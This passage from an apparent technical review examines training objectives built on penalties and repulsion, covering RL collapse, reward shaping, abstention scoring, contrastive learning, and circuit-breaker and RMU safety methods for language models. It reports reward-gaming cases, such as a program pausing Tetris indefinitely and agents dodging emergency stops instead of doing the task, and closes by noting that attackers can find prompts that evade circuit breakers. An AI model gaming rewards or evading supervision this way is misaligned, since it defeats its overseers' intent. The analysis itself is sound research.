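where λ and c set how fast the weight falls. For a single token, this makes the weight proportional to a power of the token's probability. The probability still falls towards zero, but in proportion to a power of the number of steps instead of exponentially. If the weight is proportional to the probability itself, as in TOPR, the slowdown is much the same as in unlikelihood training.

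Their strongest evidence comes from a controlled task with continuous actions, where the policy is a bell curve around a preferred action. They removed different groups of penalties while holding everything else fixed. Removing or capping the penalties on actions far from the preferred one eliminated collapses, while removing the penalties on nearby actions hardly reduced the number of collapses. In a separate test, moderate penalties led to higher rewards than training on good actions alone, but very strong penalties led to collapse.

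These results apply only partly to language models. With a bell curve of fixed width, the push grows in proportion to the distance from the bad action, so each step makes the next one larger. If each step increases the distance by 10%, the distance grows more than 100-fold in 50 steps. With a softmax, which language models use, the push on the logit has a fixed maximum, so the runaway is slower and there is less reason to choose a particular taper.

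Huo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on the Countdown number task, using a fixed set of right and wrong answers:

| Method | Solved at least once in 8 tries | Valid expressions |
|---|---|---|
| DRPO | 15.7% | 99.4% |
| Variant of TOPR | 14.4% | 99.1% |
| AsymRE | 14.4% | 99.5% |
| DPO | 8.5% | 66.2% |

The first three methods gave similar results, and all of them kept the model's output well formed. The TOPR variant compares the current model with a reference model fitted during training, rather than with the actual source of the answers, so it doesn't directly test Le Roux and colleagues' method.

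### Wrong answers that are still very likely

Zhang, Kim and colleagues found in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (November 2026) that penalties on very likely answers can contribute to collapse, even when the answers come from the current model. All the tapers above are based on the assumption that the dangerous penalties are those on unlikely answers.

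They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown with GRPO and made only one update from each batch. The model being updated was therefore the same one that had generated the answers, so every importance ratio was exactly one and clipping never took effect. Accuracy rose at first, but training collapsed within 800 steps. A KL penalty of 0.001 only delayed the collapse, and the reward fell to zero at around step 900.

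Their remedy, LGPO, ignores every answer whose tokens have an average log-probability above −0.15, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.86. Training then remained stable. When they ignored only the right answers above this threshold and kept penalising the wrong ones, training collapsed again. It also collapsed, within 100 steps, when they discarded the same share of answers at random, so the benefit didn't come just from using less data.

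This seems to conflict with the small gradient that a softmax gives a token the model is nearly certain of. Zhang and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that the Adam optimiser, like AdamW, rescales small gradients, so the probabilities of these tokens can still change meaningfully. A given change in probability also alters the distribution more when the model is nearly certain. If a token's probability p changes by a small amount d, the smallest possible KL divergence is about d²/(2p(1 − p)), which is 25 times as large at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5. The other explanation is that a wrong answer often contains many correct steps, so penalising the whole answer erodes skills the model already had. Penalties on useful searches seem to have done similar damage to search agents.

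The experiment doesn't show which of these explanations is right. It also doesn't show that penalties on likely answers would cause collapse on their own, since training still rewarded right answers that the model was less likely to give. The models had at most 3 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues tried only one strength of KL penalty. Still, the finding exposes a gap in methods designed for stale data, because TOPR, DRPO and the masks used by μ-GRPO and DeepSeek-V3.2 all leave a wrong answer at full or nearly full weight while the model is still likely to give it.

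## Agents rewarded only for avoiding penalties

An agent trained only on penalties can fail at its task even when training works perfectly. Penalizing collisions or wrong answers, unlike gradient ascent, gives training an optimum to reach, but the agent may reach it by quitting, standing still or saying nothing.

### Quitting and freezing

Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step. The episode ends when it reaches a goal 15 steps away or falls into a pit one step away, and falling into the pit loses it another 10 points. Walking to the goal returns −15 and entering the pit returns −11, so the best policy is to enter the pit. A penalty of 10 may look severe to the designer, but it is smaller than the 14 points the agent would lose on the extra steps to the goal. Walking to the goal becomes the best policy if the pit's penalty exceeds 14 or if reaching the goal earns more than 4.

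Discounting can reverse the choice. Many algorithms multiply a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below one. With γ = 0.9, the penalties for the 15 steps total only about 7.9, so the agent walks to the goal.

If a robot only loses points for collisions, the highest score it can get is 0, which it gets by standing still. Crossing the room safely also scores 0, so any risk of a collision makes moving worse than standing still. Adding a reward for arriving helps only if the reward is large enough. If the reward is 1 and each trip has a 5% chance of a collision, the robot still does best to stay put when the collision penalty is more than 20.

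Engineers often add reward terms to keep agents from freezing. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) describes a maze-walking robot that loses 0.5 for touching a wall and earns 0.02 for each step on which it moves forward faster than 5 cm per second. The bonus is meant to discourage standing still. The wall penalty is deliberately moderate, because a stronger one makes the robot avoid walls entirely and never learn to pass through gaps. *X-NavDP* (2026), on robot navigation, instead penalises a robot for moving less than 20 cm in six seconds. Such terms suggest that engineers expect freezing, but they don't show how often it would happen without them.

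### Telling a bad optimum from failed training

An agent that jumps into a pit may have found the best policy, or it may have learned badly. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, distinguishes the two cases on a five-by-five grid. The goal is eight steps away and earns 10, the nearest pits are four steps away, and the agent loses 0.1 for each ordinary step. When Jueng changed the reward for entering a pit from −10 to +5, the agent ended in a pit in all ten training runs. The best policy was still to walk to the goal, which was worth 6.4 with discounting, compared with 4.0 for a pit. But the pit was closer, and entering it ended the episode before the agent could discover the goal. Entering a pit becomes the best policy only when it earns more than about 7.8.

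More exploration could fix the first problem, but the second requires a different reward. The pits in this experiment gave a positive reward, but calculating the best policy and comparing the agent with it works for penalties too.

Without that calculation, a failure can be hard to interpret. In preliminary runs for *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a collision ended the episode, and a robot arm trained without the paper's safety term ended up colliding every time. The paper calls this a failure to learn. The reward included a penalty for each step, so crashing early would also have let the arm avoid some penalties, as in the pit example. But the arm was also rewarded for progress towards the goal, so crashing may not have been its best policy.

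### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding the same number to every reward looks harmless, but it changes the best policy when episodes differ in length. An episode of T steps gains T times the constant, so long episodes gain more than short ones. In the pit example, with no discounting, the returns become:

| Constant added to each step | Walk to the goal | Enter the pit | Wander for 100 steps |
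|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −15 | −11 | −100 |
| 0.5 | −7.5 | −10.5 | −50 |
| 2 | 15 | −9 | 100 |

The agent quits when no constant is added to its reward at each step, reaches the goal when the constant is 0.5, and wanders for as long as it can when the constant is 2. The constant changes the agent's behavior because the agent stops receiving it when the episode ends. If every episode had the same length, or if the agent kept receiving the constant forever after the episode ended, every policy would gain the same amount from it.

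Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which changes to a reward are safe in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the pit example, if the potential is minus the distance to the goal and γ is 1, each step towards the goal adds 1 to the reward and each step away subtracts 1. Over a whole episode the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving the potential of the last state minus that of the first. If every state that ends an episode has a potential of zero, every route that finishes gains the same 15 points.

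Shaping gives the agent useful feedback at every step without changing the best policy, so it can't repair a bad reward. Walking to the goal now returns 0 and entering the pit returns 4, so the pit is still the better choice by 4. Giving the pit a potential of −14 instead of zero would lower its return to −10 and fix the behaviour, but only because this amounts to an extra penalty of 14 for ending there.

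Ng and colleagues also prove that, apart from positive linear transformations, any other change to the reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. The robot arm's progress reward carries this risk. The arm earns reward for each reduction in its distance to the goal but loses none for moving away, so it could collect the reward repeatedly by moving back and forth. The penalty for each step reduces the gain from doing this.

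### Imitation rewards that favour stopping or looping

A learned reward can also have this problem. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a step came from an expert rather than the agent, and the agent gets a higher reward when D is higher. Two common reward formulas are −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log D, which is always negative. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) that these methods implicitly give a reward of zero after an episode ends. The positive formula therefore favours long episodes and the negative one favours short ones, whatever the expert did.

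In one example of the positive case, an expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while an agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. Suppose the discriminator has adapted to this agent. With natural logarithms, it gives a reward of about 0.69 for each move from 1 to 2, 1.10 for the move to the goal and zero for the step back. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the expert's route returns 1.78 and the loop returns 2.44. A better discriminator wouldn't solve this. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) considers an ideal one that gives a fixed reward for each expert action and zero for anything else. The agent can still get more reward by repeating expert actions in a loop.

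A related method, AIRL, uses the reward log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. But an untrained agent is easy to distinguish from an expert, so its rewards are mostly negative at first. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents commonly learn to end the episode early.

The sign of the reward can also make imitation look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so that a simulated hopping robot earned the same positive reward for every step. Without any expert data, the robot reached about a third of the expert's score, because most of the task was staying upright. On tasks where a robot arm had to finish quickly, the positive reward formula failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

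The remedy is to treat the end of an episode as a state that continues forever and let the discriminator learn a reward for being in it. Ending then gains value if experts end their episodes by reaching a goal, and loses value if they keep going. Expert behaviour thus anchors the value of ending, which the earlier methods had set to zero by default.

### Pausing, hovering and doing nothing

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a well-known case of stalling. Murphy's program tracked a Nintendo game's memory while a person played, found values that tended to rise, and then searched for button presses that made them rise further. It played Tetris badly, but it avoided losing by pausing the game just before the pieces filled the screen and leaving it paused. This is an anecdote about a search program, not an experiment on a trained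 network.

In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained simulated agents with a supervisor that could only press an emergency stop. The agents received −1 for a stop and 0 otherwise. In one task, the supervisor stopped a lunar lander if it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained with an existing method that only avoids interventions learned to stay away from the ground, so it avoided stops but didn't land.

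How much this matters depends on how much information the stops give about the best policy. If the supervisor stops the agent whenever it takes anything but the best action, only the best policy avoids every stop, but if the supervisor stops it only for a single bad action in a single state, a huge number of policies avoid every stop, and many of them are useless. Pronovost and colleagues prove that the existing method, with a very small entropy bonus, selects among these policies as if the task had no reward.

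The new method adds a KL penalty that keeps the agent close to an earlier policy, typically one trained to imitate demonstrations. When the penalty is very small, training chooses among the stop-free policies using the earlier policy's log-probabilities as the reward. With the penalty added, the lander landed. The method also did better on two simulated walking and running tasks, especially when the stops were uninformative and the earlier policy was good.

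The anchor's usefulness is limited by what the earlier policy has learned about the task. When Pronovost and colleagues built an earlier policy from the stop signal alone, it succeeded almost half the time, and further training barely changed its success rate. The supervisors in their tests were simulated, so the results don't show how informative a real person's interventions would be.

Penalties for side effects can favour inaction too. Such a penalty may measure how far the agent's surroundings differ from what they would have been if it had done nothing, so doing nothing incurs no penalty by definition. Suppose a cleaning robot gets 10 points for clearing a table and loses 3 for each object it moves. Clearing a table with three objects gives it a net 1 point, but clearing one with four loses it 2, so it gets more reward by leaving the second table alone.

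### Scoring rules for "I don't know"

In question answering, abstaining is the equivalent of standing still. Suppose a wrong answer scores −λ, with λ > 0, and right answers and abstentions both score 0. If a model is right with probability q, its expected score from answering is −λ(1 − q), which is never above zero, so always abstaining is optimal. Unlike the refusals that spread after unlearning, these abstentions follow directly from the objective.

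Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a rule that also rewards right answers. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. The expected score from answering is

q − (1 − q)t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when q is above t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 95% sure expects 0.5 from answering, and one that is 80% sure expects −1, so only the first should answer.

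Most tests have the opposite problem of encouraging guesses. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining, so even a wild guess scored at least as well as "I don't know".

Telling a model about a penalty isn't enough to change its behaviour. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told leading models that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. They still almost never abstained, and their expected scores quickly fell below zero, the score for abstaining every time. This is a reason to apply the penalty during training.

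### Models that stop answering during training

Penalizing wrong answers can train a model to abstain from almost every question. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. The model initially got 70% of its answers right, so answering everything would score the same on average as abstaining at λ = 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. With a penalty 1.25 times that value, the model kept answering, perhaps because its accuracy improved during training. With a penalty four times that value, about 9.4, it ended up answering at most 3% of problems.

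Adding λ to all three scores would change nothing here, unlike in the pit example, because every answer or abstention receives exactly one reward.

Near-total silence probably wasn't the best policy even with the larger penalty, since the model could still have gained by answering any problem it was more than about 90% sure of. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can fail to find this more selective policy. Suppose right answers earn 1 point, wrong answers lose 4 and abstaining earns 0, and a model is right 95% of the time on half its questions and 20% of the time on the rest. Answering earns an average of 0.75 on an easy question and −3 on a hard one, or −1.125 overall. Answering only the easy ones would average 0.375 across all questions. But if the model's tendency to answer is largely shared across questions, the quickest way to increase reward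 is to answer less everywhere. The average then rises towards zero as the model goes silent, so the reward curve looks healthy.

A KL penalty does little to stop a model from moving to complete abstention. If p is the probability of answering, the gradients of the reward and the KL penalty on the choice to answer both contain the factor p(1 − p), so both vanish as p approaches zero. The total penalty is also small. For a model that originally abstained 12% of the time, complete abstention has a KL divergence of log(1/0.12), about 2.1. At a typical penalty strength of 0.01, that subtracts only 0.02 points per question.

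Group normalisation, as in standard GRPO, can also remove the effect of the penalty's size. Once the model rarely answers, a group of eight samples usually contains at most one answer. If that answer is wrong, its advantage is about −2.6 whether the penalty was 1 or 9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. Training then favours answering whenever the model is more than 50% sure, whatever confidence threshold the developer chose.

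Che and colleagues tested the collapse on Qwen2.5-1.5B without this normalisation, using a mix of questions on which answering every one would lose points overall. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 on 500 questions that the model was good at. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000 in all three runs, which is strong evidence that penalties on hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps but recovered after more than 6,000, so the collapse isn't always permanent.

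Che and colleagues' remedy is to remove the option to abstain during training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c, and the developer discards low-confidence answers afterwards. The confidence score is 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On its own, this score has another unwanted optimum, which is to answer every question wrongly and report zero confidence. That earns a perfect 1, while a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3 averages 0.79. They therefore add 2 points for each right answer. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%.

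## Losses that push representations apart

An avoidance objective can also act on embeddings, the vectors that represent inputs inside a network. Contrastive learning, the best-known case, trains an encoder network on pairs of inputs instead of labels. A positive pair is two inputs that should get similar embeddings, typically two randomly cropped and recoloured versions of one photograph. A negative pair is two inputs that should get different embeddings, typically versions of two photographs picked at random.

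A contrastive loss pulls positive pairs together and pushes negative pairs apart, and each half acts as an anchor for the other. In *Contrastive Attraction and Contrastive Repulsion for Representation Learning*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2021) describe negative pairs as a way to keep the encoder from giving every input the same vector. Negative pairs picked at random can contain similar inputs, so the loss may push apart two photographs that both show cats.

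### Runaway repulsion and two ways to stop it

Suppose the loss only pushes points apart, and two points u and v each follow the gradient of their squared distance, ‖u − v‖². The gradient at u is 2(u − v), so with a step size of 0.05 each point moves away from the other by a tenth of the gap. The gap grows by a factor of 1.2 at every step, and after 50 steps it is about 9,100 times as wide as it was at the start. The push gets larger as the gap widens, as it does with the bell-curve policy.

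One remedy is a margin, a distance beyond which the push stops. Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, used these losses for a pair at distance D:

½D² for a positive pair

½ max(0, m − D)² for a negative pair

The push on a negative pair is m − D, where D is the distance between the two points and m is the margin. It weakens as the points separate and is zero once they are at least m apart.

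The other common remedy is to divide every embedding by its length, which places them all on a sphere of radius 1, so no two can be more than 2 apart. The table shows the gap between two points that start 0.1 apart, with the same step size throughout. On the sphere, each step moves the points along the squared-distance gradient and then rescales them to length 1.

| Steps | Squared distance, no limit | Margin of 1 | Unit sphere |
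|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 3.8 | 0.89 | 1.77 |
| 50 | 910 | 0.995 | 2.00 |

Both anchors limit the distance, but neither ensures a good arrangement. On the sphere, the average squared distance reaches its maximum whenever the average vector is zero. An encoder that sends half its inputs to one pole and half to the opposite pole therefore scores as well as one that spreads them evenly.

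### The softmax form of the loss

Most current methods compare one positive with many negatives at once. Let f(x) be the unit-length embedding of an input x, x⁺ its positive partner and x₁ to x_M the negatives. The loss is

−log [ e^(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) / (e^(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) + Σ e^(f(x)·f(x_i)/τ)) ]

This is the cross-entropy loss of a language model with similarities in place of logits. The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss.

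Suppose the similarity is 0.8 for the positive and 0.2 and −0.4 for two negatives, and the temperature τ is 0.5. Softmax gives them shares of 0.72, 0.22 and 0.07, so the loss is 0.33. The push on each negative is proportional to its share, so the nearer one is pushed about 3.3 times as hard. At a temperature of 0.1, it would be pushed about 400 times as hard.

The formula only works if the vectors lie on the unit sphere. If they could have any length, doubling all of them would multiply every inner product by four, and an encoder that already ranked the positive first could keep lowering the loss forever just by making its vectors longer.

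### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, split this loss into its two effects. They prove that as the number of negatives M grows, the loss minus log M approaches

−(1/τ) E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[log E[e^(f(x)·f(x⁻)/τ)]]

where x⁻ is a random input. The first term is lowest when both members of every positive pair have the same embedding. The second is lowest when the embeddings cover the sphere evenly, provided the encoder can achieve that.

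They then define a simpler measure of each property:

L_align = E‖f(x) − f(x⁺)‖²

L_uniform = log E[e^(−t‖f(x) − f(y)‖²)]

Here x and y are independent random inputs, and t is a constant, often 2. Each pair adds most to L_uniform when its two points are close, so clumps raise the loss. With t = 2, L_uniform on a circle is 0 if all the points coincide, −0.69 if they form two equal clumps on opposite sides and −1.57 if they spread evenly. Wang and Isola prove that the even spread is the only optimum on a circle or a sphere of any dimension. Minimizing L_uniform therefore doesn't push points apart without limit, and two clumps are not an optimum.

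A finite set of photographs can't satisfy both measures perfectly. Perfect alignment gives every version of a photograph the same vector, and a finite number of vectors can't cover a sphere evenly.

To test how much each property matters, Wang and Isola trained encoders on STL-10, a collection of small photographs, with different weights on the two measures. They then froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier to sort its embeddings into ten classes. In these runs the weight on uniformity was 1:

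| Weight on alignment | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20.5% |
| 0.0025 | 36.3% |
| 0.025 | 57.9% |
| 0.25 | 76.8% |
| 0.5 | 80.0% |
| 1 | 80.8% |
| 1.25 | 80.8% |

With uniformity alone, the encoder did only about twice as well as guessing. The damage extended beyond the final embedding to an earlier layer, where a classifier reached only 24.6%. Even a very small weight on alignment improved the result greatly, and above about 0.5 the exact weight hardly mattered. But when alignment was weighted much more heavily than uniformity, every input got the same vector.

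A second experiment started from a mediocre encoder, trained at a poorly chosen temperature, and continued training it on one measure or both. Accuracy rose steadily when training used both measures, but training on one alone improved that measure, worsened the other and lowered accuracy. This is better evidence than the correlation across encoders, because all the runs began with the same weights.

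Training on the two measures doesn't always work better than training on the softmax loss. On STL-10, the best encoder trained on the measures scored 81.2%, compared with 80.5% for the best one trained on the softmax loss alone. For sentence embeddings, the softmax loss did better at classifying film reviews, scoring 77.5% compared with 73.8% for the two measures.

### Why even spreading doesn't group similar inputs

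Suppose an encoder has to place two photographs of cats and two of dogs on a circle. The most even arrangement is a square, and there are 24 ways to assign the photographs to its corners. L_uniform has the same value for all 24. A straight line can separate the cats from the dogs in the 16 assignments where the cats are at neighbouring corners, but not in the eight where they are at opposite corners.

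Alignment brings together the vectors for crops of the same photograph, but the vectors for two different photographs of cats can still end up far apart. Something else has to bring them closer, such as crops of the two cats that look alike, or a network that tends to give similar pictures similar vectors.

The same thing happens in a recommender system whose model has almost no built-in tendencies. In *Towards Representation Alignment and Uniformity in Collaborative Filtering*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used a lookup table that stores a separate vector for every customer and every product. The random starting vectors were already well spread out, even though they contained no information about anyone's taste. They were poorly aligned, meaning that customers' vectors were not close to those of the products they had chosen. During training, alignment improved quickly while the spread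 got worse, and then the spread recovered. Recommendations improved as alignment and spread improved.

### The claim that uniformity is enough

Dillon, Kasieczka and colleagues (2021) take the opposite view in the particle-physics paper *Symmetries, Safety, and Self-Supervision*, writing that "uniformity alone is a sufficient optimization task" for a representation with discriminative power. They argue that a network can only send inputs to different points if it detects differences between them, so it has to learn features that tell them apart.

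The argument is right about telling individual inputs apart, but a network that can do this may not sort them into useful classes. It could meet the objective by detecting differences unrelated to the classes, much as the lookup table separates customers by giving each one a random vector.

Dillon and colleagues' own experiment gives the claim some support. They trained an encoder without labels on jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. They then tested whether a linear classifier using the encoder's representations could tell jets produced by top quarks from ordinary jets. To make positive pairs, they changed each jet in ways that should not matter physically, such as rotating it or slightly moving its low-energy particles.

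| Changes used to make positive pairs | AUC | Ordinary jets that pass when half the top jets do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.905 | 1 in 15 |
| Shifting the jet | 0.916 | 1 in 19 |
| Rotating the jet | 0.930 | 1 in 21 |
| Moving low-energy particles and splitting particles | 0.970 | 1 in 89 |
| All of these | 0.979 | 1 in 181 |

The AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random top jet above a random ordinary one. With no changes, the two members of a positive pair are identical, so the first row is nearly a test of uniformity alone. An AUC of 0.905 is far better than chance, but informative positive pairs cut the share of ordinary jets that pass by a factor of 12.

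The first row also doesn't show that the spreading produced the useful features. The network ignores the order of the particles in a jet and adds up its results for all of them, which is already a sensible way to summarise a jet. Without the score of an untrained network of the same design, we can't tell how much the repulsion added. On STL-10, where telling a cat from a dog takes more than a simple summary of the picture, uniformity alone did badly.

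### What the network's own biases contribute

In *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) used artificial data to isolate the network's contribution. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s, and only the first few numbers determine its class. To make a positive pair, they multiplied the remaining numbers by random factors between 0 and 1. Such pairs seem ideal for learning the classes, because the multiplication changes only numbers that don't affect the class.

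A flexible enough encoder can get around the hint. Shrinking a number doesn't change its sign, so the encoder can recover the whole original input and treat it as a separate object. It can then align every positive pair perfectly and still arrange the inputs without regard to class.

| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal solution | 4.939 | 100% |
| Spurious solution | 4.939 | 50% |
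| Multilayer perceptron | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Multilayer perceptron with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The ideal and spurious solutions have the same loss, but the ideal one classifies perfectly and the spurious one does no better than chance. The linear encoder has the worst loss in the table and almost perfect accuracy, because it is too simple to learn the spurious solution. Weight decay, a mild penalty on large weights, changed accuracy by 15 percentage points. The network and the training method therefore act as anchors, even though neither appears in the loss.

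In *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, HaoChen and Ma (2022) similarly conclude that a network of limited capacity recovers the groupings in the data that suit its architecture and ignores many others.

In some cases, a distorted solution has a lower loss than an accurate one. In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) generated data from points on a sphere and tested whether an encoder could recover the points. If a positive partner can lie anywhere on the sphere, with nearby points more likely, the encoder with the lowest loss recovers the arrangement up to a rotation or reflection. But the alterations used to make real positive pairs usually leave something fixed. Recolouring a photograph, for example, doesn't change its shapes.

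If both members of every pair have the same value in one coordinate, the encoder can bring them closer by shrinking the coordinates in which they differ. For a small distortion, alignment improves in proportion to the distortion's size, while evenness falls in proportion to its square, so some distortion always lowers the loss. Zaliaduonis and colleagues prove that, in the limit of infinitely many negatives, a distorted map achieves a lower loss than any faithful one.

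They tested this on five kinds of data, each made by applying a different fixed transformation to the points. Each score is the share of the variation in the true coordinates that a linear formula could recover from the embeddings, so a perfect score is 1.

| Transformation | Partner anywhere | One coordinate fixed | Fixed, with adapted negatives | Fixed, with matched encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
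| None | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Linear | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Neural network | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.60 | not tested |
| Patches | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Spiral | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

The adapted loss draws negatives that also share the fixed coordinate, so distorting the representation no longer lowers the loss. A faithful solution then achieves the lowest possible loss, but so do others, and the encoders recovered only part of the arrangement. An encoder built to reverse the particular transformation did much better, but its designers had the advantage of already knowing how the data had been generated.

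Zaliaduonis and colleagues compared three encoders of about the same size on the CIFAR-10 photographs. A convolutional network, which is designed around the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, did best, followed by a vision transformer and then a plain multilayer perceptron. The gap between the best and worst was larger when positive pairs didn't include different crops. These results fit the theory, but they are only weak evidence for it, because convolutional networks tend to do well on small photographs under most kinds of training.

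### Collapse with the hardest negatives

A contrastive loss can also fail in the opposite direction, by sending every input to one point even though it includes a push. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, a face-recognition system from Google, reported this when they trained on the most difficult negatives. Their loss uses triplets, each with an anchor photograph a, a positive p of the same person and a negative n of someone else. (This anchor is just the photograph to which the loss compares the other two.) All embeddings lie on the unit sphere, and the loss for a triplet is

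max(0, ‖a − p‖² − ‖a − n‖² + 0.2)

Most random triplets already satisfy the margin of 0.2, so they contribute nothing and training is slow. One remedy is to choose the hardest negative, the photo of a different person whose embedding is closest to the anchor's. Schroff and colleagues found that doing this early in training could make the model give the same output for every face.

If all the embeddings coincide, both distances are zero and every triplet has a loss of 0.2. Early in training, the hardest negative is often closer to the anchor than the positive is. With squared distances of 1.0 to the positive and 0.3 to the negative, the loss is 0.9. Halving all squared distances lowers it to 0.55, and shrinking them to zero lowers it to 0.2, so collapse reduces the loss. Collapse is also hard to reverse, because each triplet's gradient depends on the differences between its embeddings, which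 are now all zero.

Schroff and colleagues addressed this by choosing semi-hard negatives, which are farther from the anchor than the positive but still within the margin. If the squared distance is 1.0 to the positive and 1.1 to the negative, the loss is 0.1, and shrinking all distances would raise it towards 0.2. The researchers also picked negatives from within batches of about 1,800 faces, because mislabelled and badly lit photographs would have dominated the hardest cases in the whole dataset. FaceNet reached a record 99.63% accuracy on a standard face-matching test.

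Hard negatives don't always cause collapse. When Wang and colleagues compared recommender systems, one that favoured negatives with high predicted scores spread its representations better and made better recommendations than one with random negatives, but its alignment was worse. Chen and colleagues changed the loss to push harder on close negatives and pull harder on distant positives. They report better results than earlier contrastive methods, especially when some classes are much more common than others.

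### Energy-based models

The same balance between pulling and pushing occurs in energy-based models, which give each possible input x a number E(x), called its energy. Low energy means high probability:

p(x) = e^(−E(x))/Z

Z is the sum of e^(−E) over all inputs, where E is an input's energy, and it is usually impossible to calculate. Training avoids calculating it by lowering the energy of real examples and raising the energy of samples the model generates. These samples are the negatives, and the loss for one real example and one sample is E(real) − E(sample).

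With only the negative half of the loss, the model could raise every energy by the same amount forever. The loss would keep falling, but the probabilities wouldn't change, because Z would shrink by the same factor as each unnormalized probability. Including real data prevents this, because a constant added to both energies cancels in their difference. It also gives training a stopping point, because the average upward and downward pushes cancel once the model's samples have the same distribution as the data.

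That balance requires good samples, and in practice the sampling procedure runs for only a limited number of steps. If it keeps producing samples unlike those the model really favours, the gap between the two energies can keep growing. Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, therefore added a penalty on the size of both energies:

E(real) − E(sample) + α(E(real)² + E(sample)²)

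The loss can't fall below −1/(2α). With α = 0.1, its lowest value is −5, reached when real examples have an energy of −5 and samples have an energy of +5. Training also limited how sharply the energy could change between similar inputs.

The penalty can't replace the real data. If training only raised the energy of samples, the penalty would prevent divergence, but the penalised loss would be lowest with an energy of 5 everywhere. The model would then treat every input, including pure noise, as equally likely.

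### Pushing a language model's activations away from harmful states

Two safety methods apply such pushes to a language model's activations, the vectors computed in its intermediate layers. Both aim to make the model unable to continue with harmful text, whatever prompt led to it. A plain push away from the original activations would keep moving them further away without limit, like the two points in the first table, so each method limits the push in a different way.

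Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced circuit breakers in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Let h₀ be the original model's activation at some point in a harmful text and h the activation of the model in training. The loss on harmful text is

max(0, cos(h, h₀))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The loss is 1 at most, and once the vectors are at right angles both the loss and its gradient are zero. On ordinary text, a second term penalises the distance ‖h − h₀‖. It does the job of a retain loss, but on activations instead of words.

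RMU, the unlearning method already familiar from its random target vector, comes from *The WMDP Benchmark*, by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024). Its loss on hazardous text is

‖h − cu‖²

where u is a random direction that stays fixed throughout training and c sets the length of the target. RMU also penalises changes to activations on ordinary text. Since it gives each activation a definite destination, its loss isn't an avoidance objective in the strict sense. The push shrinks as the activation approaches the target.

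If an activation has 4,096 numbers, there are 4,095 independent directions at right angles to the original, and the circuit-breaker loss is equally low for all of them. RMU's loss has a single target point, but that point is arbitrary, so it doesn't specify a sensible reply either, as the gibberish from R²MU illustrated.

Ablations, which remove or replace one part of a method at a time, suggest that the details of the anchor matter. Zou and colleagues found that the right-angle loss worked better than versions that aimed for a random direction. They also got a better balance between safety and usefulness when the retained text included examples of the model refusing harmful requests. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2025) found that RMU was less effective in middle and later layers.

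Both methods preserve general ability fairly well on standard tests, but they work reliably only on prompts similar to their training examples. A harmless chemistry question may produce activations close to those of a dangerous one, so pushing away the dangerous question's activations can also affect how the model answers the harmless one. Preference training has a similar problem when good and bad answers have similar embeddings. An attacker can also search for a harmful prompt whose activations are unlike any in the training set.

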